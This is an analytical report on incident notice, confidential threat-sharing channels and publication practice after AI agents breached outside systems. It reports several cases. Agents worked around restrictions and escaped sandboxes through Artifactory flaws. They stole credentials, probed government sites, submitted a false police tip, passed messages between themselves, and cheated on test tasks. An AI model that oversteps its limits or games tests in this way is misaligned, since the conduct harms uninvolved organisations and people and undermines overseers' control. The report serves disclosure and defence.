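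On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions its model Claude had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

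According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

| Case (2026) | Event | Developer found it | Affected organisation told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by the prime minister |
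| OpenAI, three other Australian agencies | June | Mid-August | 10, 18 and 24 September | By 28 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | July | Not stated | About two months after the tip | October |
| Google, three companies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | After a delay of nearly two months |

The Google case should be left out of a ranking of slow notices, because Google or the laboratory may have told the three companies immediately without announcing it publicly, which would have been reasonable. The case also raises the question of who should send the notice when one company trains the model and another runs it. The laboratory seems better placed to send the first one, because it was running the test and should know which systems the agent reached. A testing contract could require the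 laboratory to notify affected organisations and copy in the developer, who could notify them if the laboratory failed to.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the stolen credentials on the day it made the connection, but it took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. This may be because its responders were dealing with a live emergency in July, while in August a review had found something two months old. But the weakness at Services Australia was still there on 15 September, and anyone else could have found it.

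There was no break-in to repair in the police case, but a notice was still useful because a false tip about a murder could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. To find and discard the tip, the police would need its exact text and the time it was submitted. Developers should therefore not limit notices to cases where an agent defeated a security measure.

### Whether to wait for the full investigation

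OpenAI says it delayed because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The company had some reason to be careful. Early findings are often wrong, and a false alarm could lead an agency to take down a public service unnecessarily. A review of billions of runs will also produce many doubtful cases. At the Victorian Department of Health, for example, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and retrieved aggregate survey data, and OpenAI says it is unclear whether this information was meant to be accessible. If developers sent warnings about every odd request, recipients would soon stop reading them.

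But the agency can often resolve such doubts faster than the developer. OpenAI might not be able to tell from its transcripts whether Victoria had meant to expose that key, whereas the people who run the system could probably find out in an afternoon. The Record had to reconstruct the Medicare portal's guest access from archived copies of the site, but Services Australia could have checked its own settings.

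The delay did not make the Medicare email accurate either. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found "no evidence" that the model accessed credentials, but on 28 September it wrote that the model had retrieved some. Waiting was supposed to prevent this kind of error. A recipient who believed the first email might have left stolen passwords in use. An email in mid-August could have contained the same mistake, but it would have reached the agency four weeks earlier, and a label such as "preliminary" would have encouraged staff to replace the credentials anyway.

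A rough calculation suggests that the bar for early notice should be low. Suppose a false alarm would waste two days of the recipient's staff time, a second intruder using the same weakness would take up 200 days, and the developer's finding has an even chance of being right. Notifying immediately would waste an expected one day. It would save an expected 100 days multiplied by the chance that a second intruder would arrive during the wait and that the notice would prevent the intrusion. Early notice is worthwhile if that chance is above 1 percent. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds under large changes to them because a private false alarm does little harm compared with a break-in. A public false alarm would do much more harm than a private one.

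The case for waiting is therefore strongest when an incident leaves the recipient with nothing urgent to do. Even then, the developer should be careful about deciding this alone. OpenAI has not explained its disclosure thresholds, but it says the activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare fell below them because the statistics its agents retrieved seemed to be public. The agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. A security team would want to know that, if only to check that every attempt failed.

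A developer can get most of the benefits of both early and complete notice by sending two messages. It should send the first within a day or so of finding access that it can't explain as ordinary public use, and the second when its investigation has produced a fuller account. It could report failed attempts and doubtful cases in a weekly batch, unless an attack is still under way.

### What a notice should contain

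The first line should state that the sender's AI agent entered the recipient's systems. The Medicare email described what the model had done but presented it as a vulnerability, and Services Australia handled it as one. Its security chief told colleagues on 14 September about "a potential vulnerability". Staff respond to a vulnerability report by checking whether the flaw exists, but when they learn of an intrusion they also save logs, look for stolen credentials and call the national cybersecurity agency. If the email had called the event an intrusion, staff might have taken some of those steps sooner.

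| Item | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|
| Systems and files the agent read, changed or created | Replace exposed credentials, restore altered files and remove anything left behind |
| Dates and times, with the time zone | Find the matching log entries and save them before routine deletion |
| How the agent got in | Close the weakness and look for it on other systems |
| Accounts, network addresses and requests the agent used | Separate the agent's activity from that of other intruders |
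| Whether the agent has stopped, and how the developer knows | Decide whether to disconnect anything |
| Where the data went | Ask for deletion once investigators have finished with it |
| Evidence the developer has kept, and for how long | Request copies, including the relevant part of the agent transcript |
| What the developer has not yet checked | Take precautions where the facts are missing |
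| A named contact who can answer technical questions | Get answers the same day |

The row on accounts and addresses is more important than it may seem. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, linked OpenAI to groups of agents that probed the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites in May and June. The agents tried standard attacks such as SQL injection, which enters database commands into a web form. A log from those weeks could contain several agents' attempts as well as the usual criminal traffic. With a list of the addresses OpenAI's agents used, the institute could remove those entries and examine the rest.

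The developer may not have all of this at first. It should send what it has and mark the gaps, since the recipient can begin with only the method of entry and the time. It should also say whether and when it plans to publish. The tabled emails show that Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

### Where to send it

Critics of OpenAI have emphasised that it sent the email to a public inbox. The choice had some logic, because the address existed to receive security tip-offs from outsiders, but it suited a researcher reporting a flaw better than a company reporting that its own agent had broken in. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, and a phone call could have reached its analysts four days before the Monday night when they were examining the problem.

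Small delays like this one matter if the recipient has a deadline. Suppose a 72-hour limit had applied to Services Australia. It would have expired early on Sunday 13 September if counted from the email's arrival, or on Monday afternoon if counted from when staff first saw the email. The agency did not confirm the vulnerability until Tuesday.

A developer should send the notice to the organisation's security team and, for a serious intrusion, copy it to the national response team (in Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate). The national team can usually reach the right person, and it may see that other organisations have the same weakness. The national team is also the best route to a small organisation with no security staff. The developer should still notify the organisation directly, because government offices pass messages on slowly. If nobody acknowledges the notice within a working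 day, the developer should phone.

Recipients also need a way to check that the notice is real. An unexpected email claiming that an AI company's model has broken into a server, and offering to send evidence, looks a lot like a scam. The developer could publish a telephone number and a reference number system on its website so recipients can confirm the message without clicking on anything in it.

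The organisation being notified also has a responsibility to seek details. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the company offered a briefing. It could have asked about the credentials in the first week. After one developer discloses a case, governments can also ask other developers whether they have found any. At the October hearing, Anthropic said a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems.

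### What Australia plans to require

The government commissioned a rapid review of its own arrangements. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released the review's *Terms of Reference* on 24 September. They cover reporting thresholds and pathways, the roles of government agencies, notification requirements for AI companies, and whether existing penalties deter AI-driven incidents. On 10 November the government accepted and published all 18 of the review's recommendations, but it has withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

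Recommendation 3 is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for cyber incidents involving agents. Some headlines went further. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Australia to Mandate AI Breach Reporting, Create Regulator After OpenAI Breach* (2026) says that AI companies will have to report breaches, which is what Albanese announced. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

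The bill is supposed to create an AI safety regulator that can impose "significant penalties", including on companies that do not notify the government "rapidly". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists the other obligations under consideration for companies: maintaining security controls, managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation of their models, publishing safety frameworks and responding to updated standards.

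In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline starting when OpenAI discovered the incident on 12 August would have required notice by 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived. It would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery.

Under the announced plan, companies would notify the government. In June the affected organisation was a government agency, so one message could have informed both the government and the affected organisation. If an agent enters a private hospital, the hospital will hear about it only if the government passes the message on or the developer sends a second one. The bill should require developers to notify the affected organisation directly, except when the police ask for a delay.

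Two of the recommendations could conflict. Recommendation 8 is to consider a criminal "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that it did not take reasonable steps to stop. Fear of prosecution could make companies slower to send notices. Recommendation 4 is to protect developers' disclosures in the way that Australia's "Limited Use" rules already restrict what officials can do with information about cyber incidents. The government could reconcile the two by protecting the contents of a prompt notice while letting prosecutors prove the same facts from other evidence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. If that happens, protecting prompt notices will matter more, since the executives at risk would decide when to send them.

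## Confidential channels for sharing technical details

Hugging Face and OpenAI each found the outside account where the agents were storing data, but until 20 July neither knew that the other had found it too. If Hugging Face had sent the account's name to the large AI developers as soon as it found the account, OpenAI could have searched its records and might have recognised its agents sooner. Posting the name publicly would also have reached OpenAI, but it would have exposed the name to anyone who wanted to collect the stolen credentials stored there. Defenders therefore need ways to share such details with each other without attackers or the press seeing them.

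### The Traffic Light Protocol

Defenders usually label sensitive messages using the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which limits how far recipients may share them. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the current definitions in *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, version 2.0. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Label | Who else may see the information | Example from an AI-driven incident |
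|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody beyond the individual recipients, such as the people in a meeting | A developer's suspicion that a named customer is behind an attack |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A list of a victim's servers that are still exposed |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know | The address of a server that agents are using as a base |
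| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Behavioural signs and rules for detecting them |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Instructions for installing a fix |

Under TLP:AMBER, "clients" means people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient, so a security company can pass a warning to the customers it protects. A recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the sender.

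The labels depend mostly on trust. FIRST does not intend them to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a public body might have to release even a TLP:RED document if no exemption applies. Some groups enforce the labels with their own rules. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's sharing centre, has written them into its operating rules, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) gives US agencies guidance on using them.

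An analyst who pastes a report marked TLP:AMBER under the Traffic Light Protocol into a hosted AI model sends it to the model's developer. This may be acceptable under a suitable contract, since companies already keep labelled emails on outside providers' servers, but it is unwise if the developer might also have built the attacking agent. The protocol lets senders add restrictions, and "do not upload to hosted models" would be a useful one for reports on AI-driven incidents.

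TLP:AMBER can also stop a victim from asking AI developers whether an agent is theirs. For example, a bank that receives a suspicious address from its sector centre under that label cannot forward it to a developer. Senders who want an agent identified should give recipients permission to ask developers.

### STIX and what it leaves out

Copying addresses out of emails by hand is slow, so defenders also use STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format that security software can read. A committee at the standards body OASIS maintains it, along with TAXII, a protocol for moving the files between servers.

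A STIX file consists of objects and the links between them. Suppose a victim wants to warn others about a rented server that an agent used as a base. The victim creates an "indicator" object containing the server's address as a search pattern, the dates when the pattern is valid and a confidence score from 0 to 100. It links the indicator to an "attack pattern" that describes the technique, and attaches a TLP label. A recipient's software then searches its logs for the address. If it finds a match, the recipient can send back a "sighting", so both organisations know they may have the same intruder. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* requires products to exchange attack patterns, campaigns and confidence scores correctly, among other things.

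STIX 2.1 has no object for an AI model or agent. A sender can list the harness as a "tool" and put the model's name in a note, but recipients' software cannot reliably search free text. The sender can instead define an extension, which OASIS's draft *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025) covers. In *Implementation observation concerning STIX trust-score modelling*, an April 2026 exchange between Mates and Studer, Studer wrote that the committee planned to discuss a repository of common extensions. Without a common extension for AI, two companies could record the same model under different field names and never notice the match.

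Indicators from an agent also go out of date quickly, because agents can keep moving their control servers, as they did in July. A sender can set an early expiry date on each address and keep the attack pattern valid for longer.

### What an AI-driven incident adds to the package

An ordinary package of technical details contains addresses, file fingerprints and a description of the attacker's techniques. For an AI-driven incident, the package can also include four other kinds of information, most of which only the AI developer holds.

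| Addition | What another defender can do with it | Main risk in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Search for the same instructions in other accounts | They may show how to get around a model's safeguards |
| Agent transcript | Find other victims, and attempts that failed | It may contain stolen passwords, personal data and false statements |
| Model and harness | Ask the right developer for help | A wrong name sends people to the wrong company |
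| Account data | Check whether the same customer uses other AI services | The account holder may be innocent, for example if someone stole the account |

Few recipients need all of this. A hospital that wants to know whether the agent is in its network can use the addresses and the method of entry, but the prompts would be of little use to it, and it would have to keep them secret. Other AI developers have more use for prompts and account data. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers already spread an operation across several AI companies, which is the best argument for giving developers these details.

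Developers could compare suspicious accounts without swapping customer lists. Each company would convert its suspects' email addresses into hashes (codes computed from the addresses), and the companies would look for matches. Each would learn mainly about accounts it already had. Anyone with a hash can test it against a list of likely addresses, so the hashes would need nearly as much protection as the addresses.

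Agent transcripts are the hardest to share safely. A developer that uses a plain text search to remove secrets from a transcript could miss most of them, as happened with the encoded logs at Hugging Face, and then send them to every recipient. It would be safer to send short extracts that a person has checked and keep the full transcript for investigators.

### The sharing bodies

The next table covers the main US channels that already exist.

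| Channel | Who may take part | What they share | Signs of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector information-sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), such as FS-ISAC and Health-ISAC | Organisations in the sector | Indicators and warnings about threats to the sector | Established networks, some of them more than 25 years old |
| CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, January 2025 | AI developers, providers and users, voluntarily | Details of attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, following checklists | Two exercises in 2024 helped to shape it |
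| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, launched October 2024 | Anyone can submit a case; MITRE considers organisations that do so for membership | Anonymised data on attacks and accidents involving AI systems | More than 15 organisations worked on the project behind it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, all large AI developers or their backers | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities | All members had signed a sharing agreement by March 2025 |

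These are signs that people have built channels, but they don't show that a warning has stopped an agent. Confidential channels leave little public evidence, though their operators could still publish how many warnings they sent and how many sightings recipients reported back, without naming anyone.

CISA's playbook and MITRE's scheme also mainly cover attacks on AI systems. A hospital that suspects an AI attacker would go to Health-ISAC, while the company that could identify the agent belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. In July, this separation would have left Hugging Face and OpenAI without an obvious common channel.

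The planned AI Information-Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) could bring the two sides together. Cybersecurity Dive reported that President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned the work of setting it up to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Cyber Director's office. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 CISA's Nick Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when the centre would be ready.

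The White House has since announced a different group, in which AI developers and providers of essential services will share information on security vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The group would include the right companies, but the plan concerns flaws that someone might exploit, whereas a victim looking for an agent's owner needs to exchange traces of an attack.

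*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an industry group, the Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance, intends to set up a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for intelligence on threats involving agents. A week earlier, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) had pointed out who had not joined the alliance. Missing members matter more here than in most trade groups, because an exchange cannot trace an agent to a developer that does not take part. If there were several exchanges, each with only some developers as members, a victim would also not know which one to contact.

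### Legal protection for companies that share

Companies worry that a regulator, a competitor or a customer's lawyer will use what they share against them. Three laws reduce this risk in different ways. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers voluntary sharing of threat information. CIRCIA covers incident reports to CISA, although the final rule needed to make reporting mandatory had not been issued as of 10 November. SB 53 covers AI developers' reports to California (Counsel Stack reproduces its reporting section).

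| Risk to the sender | 2015 act | CIRCIA | SB 53's reporting section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records requests | Exempt once shared with the federal government | Exempt | Exempt under California's law |
| Use by regulators | They may not use it to regulate the sender's lawful activities | They may not base enforcement solely on the report, with some exceptions | No limit |
| Lawsuits | None over sharing that follows the act's rules | None over filing; the report cannot serve as evidence | No protection |
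| Loss of legal privilege | Sharing with the federal government does not waive it | Filing does not waive it | Not addressed |
| Competition law | Companies may exchange threat information | Not addressed | Not addressed |

CIRCIA protects incident reports and drafts written solely to prepare them. Courts can still order a company to hand over the underlying logs, so it can't hide evidence by attaching it to a report.

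SB 53 protects reports less than the word "confidential" suggests. The state can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after "strongly" considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. A California law cannot exempt a copy held by the federal government from federal records requests. The law does not list affected organisations or other AI developers as recipients. The reports would not help them much anyway, since the only required contents are a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

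The 2015 act matters most for sharing between companies, and it is close to expiring. Congress wanted companies to share with each other as well as with the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. The act lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November until 30 January 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). It then lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026. A stopgap measure now keeps it in force until 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). That was still the expiry date when Bureaucracy Times published *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* on 23 November 2026.

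Industry wants the protections extended through 2035. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) covers a letter to Congress in which AI has become part of the case for renewal. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, chair of the responsible Senate committee, who insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

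Data Protection Report notes that sharing continued during the lapse in the autumn of 2025, though companies had to reassess the risks. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* advised them to keep evaluating their practices. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the February renewal was retroactive to the original expiry. That helped companies that had kept sharing, but nobody deciding whether to send a warning in October 2025 could count on it. Even one day of legal review would be a harmful delay in responding to a fast-moving agent.

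Meetings have also lost some legal protection. DHS has replaced a council where companies could discuss incidents without fear of antitrust or regulatory consequences. The new council, ANCHOR-CI, lacks those protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

### Where the protection runs out

Even with the 2015 act in force, it may cover only part of an agent transcript. The act protects "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe things like a vulnerability or a way of defeating a security control. An extract that shows how an agent got into a server should qualify, but the customer's payment details, the developer's guesses about the customer's motives and the rest of the conversation may not.

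The act also requires senders to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. This is manageable for a list of addresses but harder for a long agent transcript, because the agent may have read a customer database and quoted parts of it in its reasoning, and the sender has to find every quotation.

Companies that share information with one another may lose privilege over it, because the act preserves privilege only for information they give to the federal government. Lawyers often commission the forensic report after a breach so that they can argue it is privileged, and then advise against showing it to anyone. That argument can still fail, as it did in 2020, when a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give its forensic firm's report to customers who were suing over a data breach. A company can avoid most of this problem by sharing a separate technical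 file that lists addresses, times and methods and contains no legal analysis.

Competition law is a smaller obstacle to exchanging attack data than companies sometimes suggest. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to concern them, and that statement would still help if the act lapsed. The legal position is less certain when AI developers discuss the capabilities of unreleased models, as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows. Such details may be important for safety, but they are commercially sensitive and often fall outside the definition of a threat indicator.

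The protections mostly do not apply across borders. A German hospital that sends logs to a US sharing centre cannot use the 2015 act as a defence under EU data protection law. The EU's NIS2 directive encourages voluntary sharing arrangements, but it does not give American companies immunity in the US. A victim who traces an attack to a hosted Chinese model may have no confidential channel to the model's developer. National response teams can pass on a request through their own contacts, which works best between friendly governments.

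### How the Artifactory flaws became public

Security researchers already have a working routine for handling software flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix. The finder and the maker then publish the flaw and the fix together, usually with credit to the finder. The flaw gets a number in the public CVE catalogue so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one.

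OpenAI followed this routine after its agents escaped to the internet through JFrog's Artifactory, a program that stores and delivers software packages. According to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), OpenAI reported the flaws "responsibly and immediately". JFrog wrote and tested a fix, installed it for customers on its cloud service and told customers who run their own copies to upgrade. On 27 July it published 13 numbered flaws, eight rated high and five medium, along with the software versions that fix them. Willison counted eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff in the notes for one release.

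OpenAI had written about a single unknown flaw and JFrog about several, a discrepancy that it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* listed as an open question. OpenAI's update largely resolves it. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* quotes the company as saying that it disclosed the flaw the agents had used "along with other Artifactory vulnerabilities" that its models found during a review. When it-daily's article was written, neither company had confirmed which of the numbered flaws let the agents out.

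The upgrade fixes all the vulnerabilities, so customers need to know which one was involved only if they want to check whether anyone has already used it, because that determines which logs to search. JFrog could give customers those details under TLP:AMBER without publishing instructions for attackers.

JFrog also says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but does not say which event it means. If it means the takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July, the fix was fast but did not prevent the intrusion. JFrog was writing about its own product and an important partner, which makes its praise for the cooperation somewhat less credible.

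Publishing a flaw carries risk even when everything goes well, because attackers read the notices too. On 28 August, JFrog disclosed a critical flaw in Artifactory, along with a fix and a temporary workaround for customers who could not upgrade quickly. According to SecurityWeek, attackers began exploiting it within days. Customers on JFrog's cloud already had the fix, but those running their own copies had to apply the fix or workaround before attackers reached them.

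They may have to run such races more often. JFrog lists 43 advisories for Artifactory dated between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with 20 from December 2021 to January 2026. Some of the 43 may not have come from AI models, but models that can find flaws in batches will strain a routine built around occasional reports. Grouping fixes into fewer releases would reduce the work for customers but leave some known flaws open for longer.

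The routine has no equivalent for the agents themselves. JFrog could repair Artifactory once and send everyone the same fix, but nobody can issue a patch that stops other developers' agents from looking for test answers on other people's servers. To prevent that, developers would have to tell each other how their tests went wrong.

### Aviation's confidential reports

People in aviation have been able to report their mistakes confidentially for fifty years. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while descending to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

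The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it because pilots did not trust their regulator with reports of their own mistakes. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of something that went wrong. Analysts may call with questions, then remove names and other identifying details. They add the account to a public database and alert whoever can fix the hazard.

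Pilots also have an incentive to report. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, provided the pilot has no violation on record from the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA refers those reports to the authorities. The system has received more than two million reports.

MITRE, which also runs a data-sharing programme for airlines and the FAA, has cited that programme as a precedent for its AI incident scheme. Keeping the collector separate from the regulator would also work well for AI incidents, because an AI company's engineers might tell a neutral body about a worrying test even if they would never tell the AI Office or a state attorney general.

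Anonymity would protect AI companies less well than it protects pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few companies training the most capable models. If six companies could have written a report and one technical detail rules out four of them, a reader has an even chance of guessing the right one. Removing the detail protects the company, but may also remove what others could have learned from the report.

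Hackers would study a public database of AI near misses for ideas, which isn't a risk with mountain safety reports. The full reports would therefore need Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels to limit sharing, and the public edition would have to be much vaguer. The database would also be too slow for an attack in progress, since it would work like NASA's aviation reporting system, where analysts look for patterns in past incidents and don't handle emergencies in flight.

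The waiver is even harder to copy. It works for individuals who fear losing their licence over an honest mistake. An AI company that reports an intrusion may be describing a crime against someone else, and the victim would reasonably object if a confidential report made the company immune. The aviation scheme excludes accidents and crimes, which suggests that an AI scheme should protect reports of near misses and leave completed intrusions to the ordinary duties to notify and report.

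On 27 June, OpenAI discovered that agents were using an internal service as a message board, a finding that would have suited such a system. Under a ten-day window, the report would have been due by 7 July. A report filed that day would probably have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but other developers could have used it to check whether agents in their own tests were leaving each other messages.

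## What to publish, and when

Confidential channels reach only their members. Everyone else, such as a small firm checking its servers or a legislator drafting a bill, depends on what companies choose to publish. Fischer and Presta write that AI companies currently decide for themselves what to disclose after an agent breaks out, and when and how to do it. The decision is easier if the company considers each fact separately, because the reasons to publish and the reasons to withhold mostly apply to different facts.

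### Which facts each reason covers

| Reason | Facts it applies to |
|---|---|
| Publish so that others can defend themselves | How the agent got in, indicators of compromise, available fixes |
| Publish so that outsiders can check the claims | The evidence that an AI was involved, and how the company counted any figures |
| Publish so that policy rests on facts | Dates, kind of victim, harm, root cause, who made the main decisions |
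| Publish so that developers answer for their agents | The developer's name, the warnings it had, when it told the victim, what it has changed |
| Hold back because a flaw is unfixed | The exact flaw and how to exploit it |
| Hold back to prevent copying | Prompts that defeated a model's safeguards, working attack code |
| Hold back to protect an investigation | Accounts and servers that investigators are still watching |
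| Hold back to protect victims | Their names, personal data, any passwords in a transcript |

Publishing root causes helps other developers as well as legislators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both companies traced much of the trouble in their tests to minor operational mistakes that let agents get online, and to tasks so hard that the agents resorted to cheating. Other developers can check their own tests for both problems without knowing who the victims were.

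Coordinated disclosure already determines most of the timing for software flaws. OpenAI avoids public bug trackers by default when it reports flaws in other companies' products. Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses the agents had used to get in, then described those weaknesses publicly on 16 July 2026.

Publishing general methods carries a smaller risk of copying than it first appears. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that free frameworks such as PentAGI now reproduce much of the scaffolding that state-linked attackers had to build in 2025, so an outline of that scaffolding gives criminals little they could not download. The exact wording used to bypass a particular model's safeguards is more dangerous to publish, and few defenders need it.

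Protecting an investigation is a good reason to stay silent when a person is behind the attack, because that person can read the news and move to new servers. It is a weak reason after an unintended intrusion, because there is usually nobody to tip off once the developer has stopped its agents.

Transcripts are the hardest case because every reason in the table applies to some part of a transcript. On 3 August, Delangue of Hugging Face said AI companies should be required to report attacks by agents and publish the traces. *The First AI Agent Cyberattack Was Defended With a Chinese Open Model* (Goryachev, 2026) points out that a full trace can expose a model's capabilities and a customer's data along with the attack path. Redacted extracts would give the public most of the benefit, as long as someone outside the company can see the rest.

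### Anthropic's espionage report

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It spent ten days banning accounts, notifying affected organisations and working with authorities, and published its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, on 13 November.

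The figure that attracted the most attention was that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic based it on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" but did not explain how it turned these into a percentage. In one of the report's two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, the AI's share in these examples was between 86 and 99 percent.

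The AI's share would be much lower if it were measured by decisions. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided what data to take. They had also built the software that ran the operation. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described building that software as the hardest part. The full report applies the percentage mainly to tactical work, but Anthropic's shorter public summary applies it to "the campaign", which would seem to include building the software.

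The summary also contained an error about speed. It originally gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error was serious because Anthropic had cited speed as proof that the AI was working autonomously. Anthropic did record the correction at the foot of the page.

One of security researchers' two main complaints was that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that it gave defenders nothing to act on and that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques for which detections already existed. A specialist known as djnn told The Stack that such reports usually include details such as domain names, file fingerprints and the attackers' techniques coded in ATT&CK. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published indicators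 in its own report on a suspected Chinese group using AI.

The other complaint was about evidence for the AI's role. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wrote that outsiders still did not know how often people had to intervene or which tasks AI had accelerated. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta competed with Anthropic and released such models, so both sides had a stake in the argument.

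Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. Klein also conceded that the operation was not "fully automatic or fully agentic".

The private sharing reasonably answers part of the first complaint, because it protected organisations with access to those channels, and some of the addresses had probably gone out of date by November. But a company without a sharing agreement could not search its September logs for the intruder, and with about 30 known targets, there may have been others that Anthropic could not see. The reply does not address the second complaint. Even a complete list of the attackers' servers would not show how much of the work the AI did. To check that, outsiders would need the number of human messages, a definition of a "task" and redacted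 extracts from the transcripts.

Anthropic released more detail in June 2026, in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) coded the campaign as 30 ATT&CK techniques across 13 tactics and described how the group had connected Claude Code to open-source hacking tools on a machine running Kali Linux. This supplied one item on djnn's list, 202 days after the original report. It could not settle the argument about autonomy because, as Guru and colleagues point out, ATT&CK has no entries for an AI choosing its next step.

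Their study also shows how a developer can inform policy without exposing victims. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned and gives only totals, such as the number that used Claude to move through a victim's network (54). The study includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the totals do not represent all misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report then included indicators for several groups and described the victims only as "an airline" or "an energy company". On indicators, at least, Anthropic has moved towards what the critics wanted.

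### Hugging Face's timeline and OpenAI's case series

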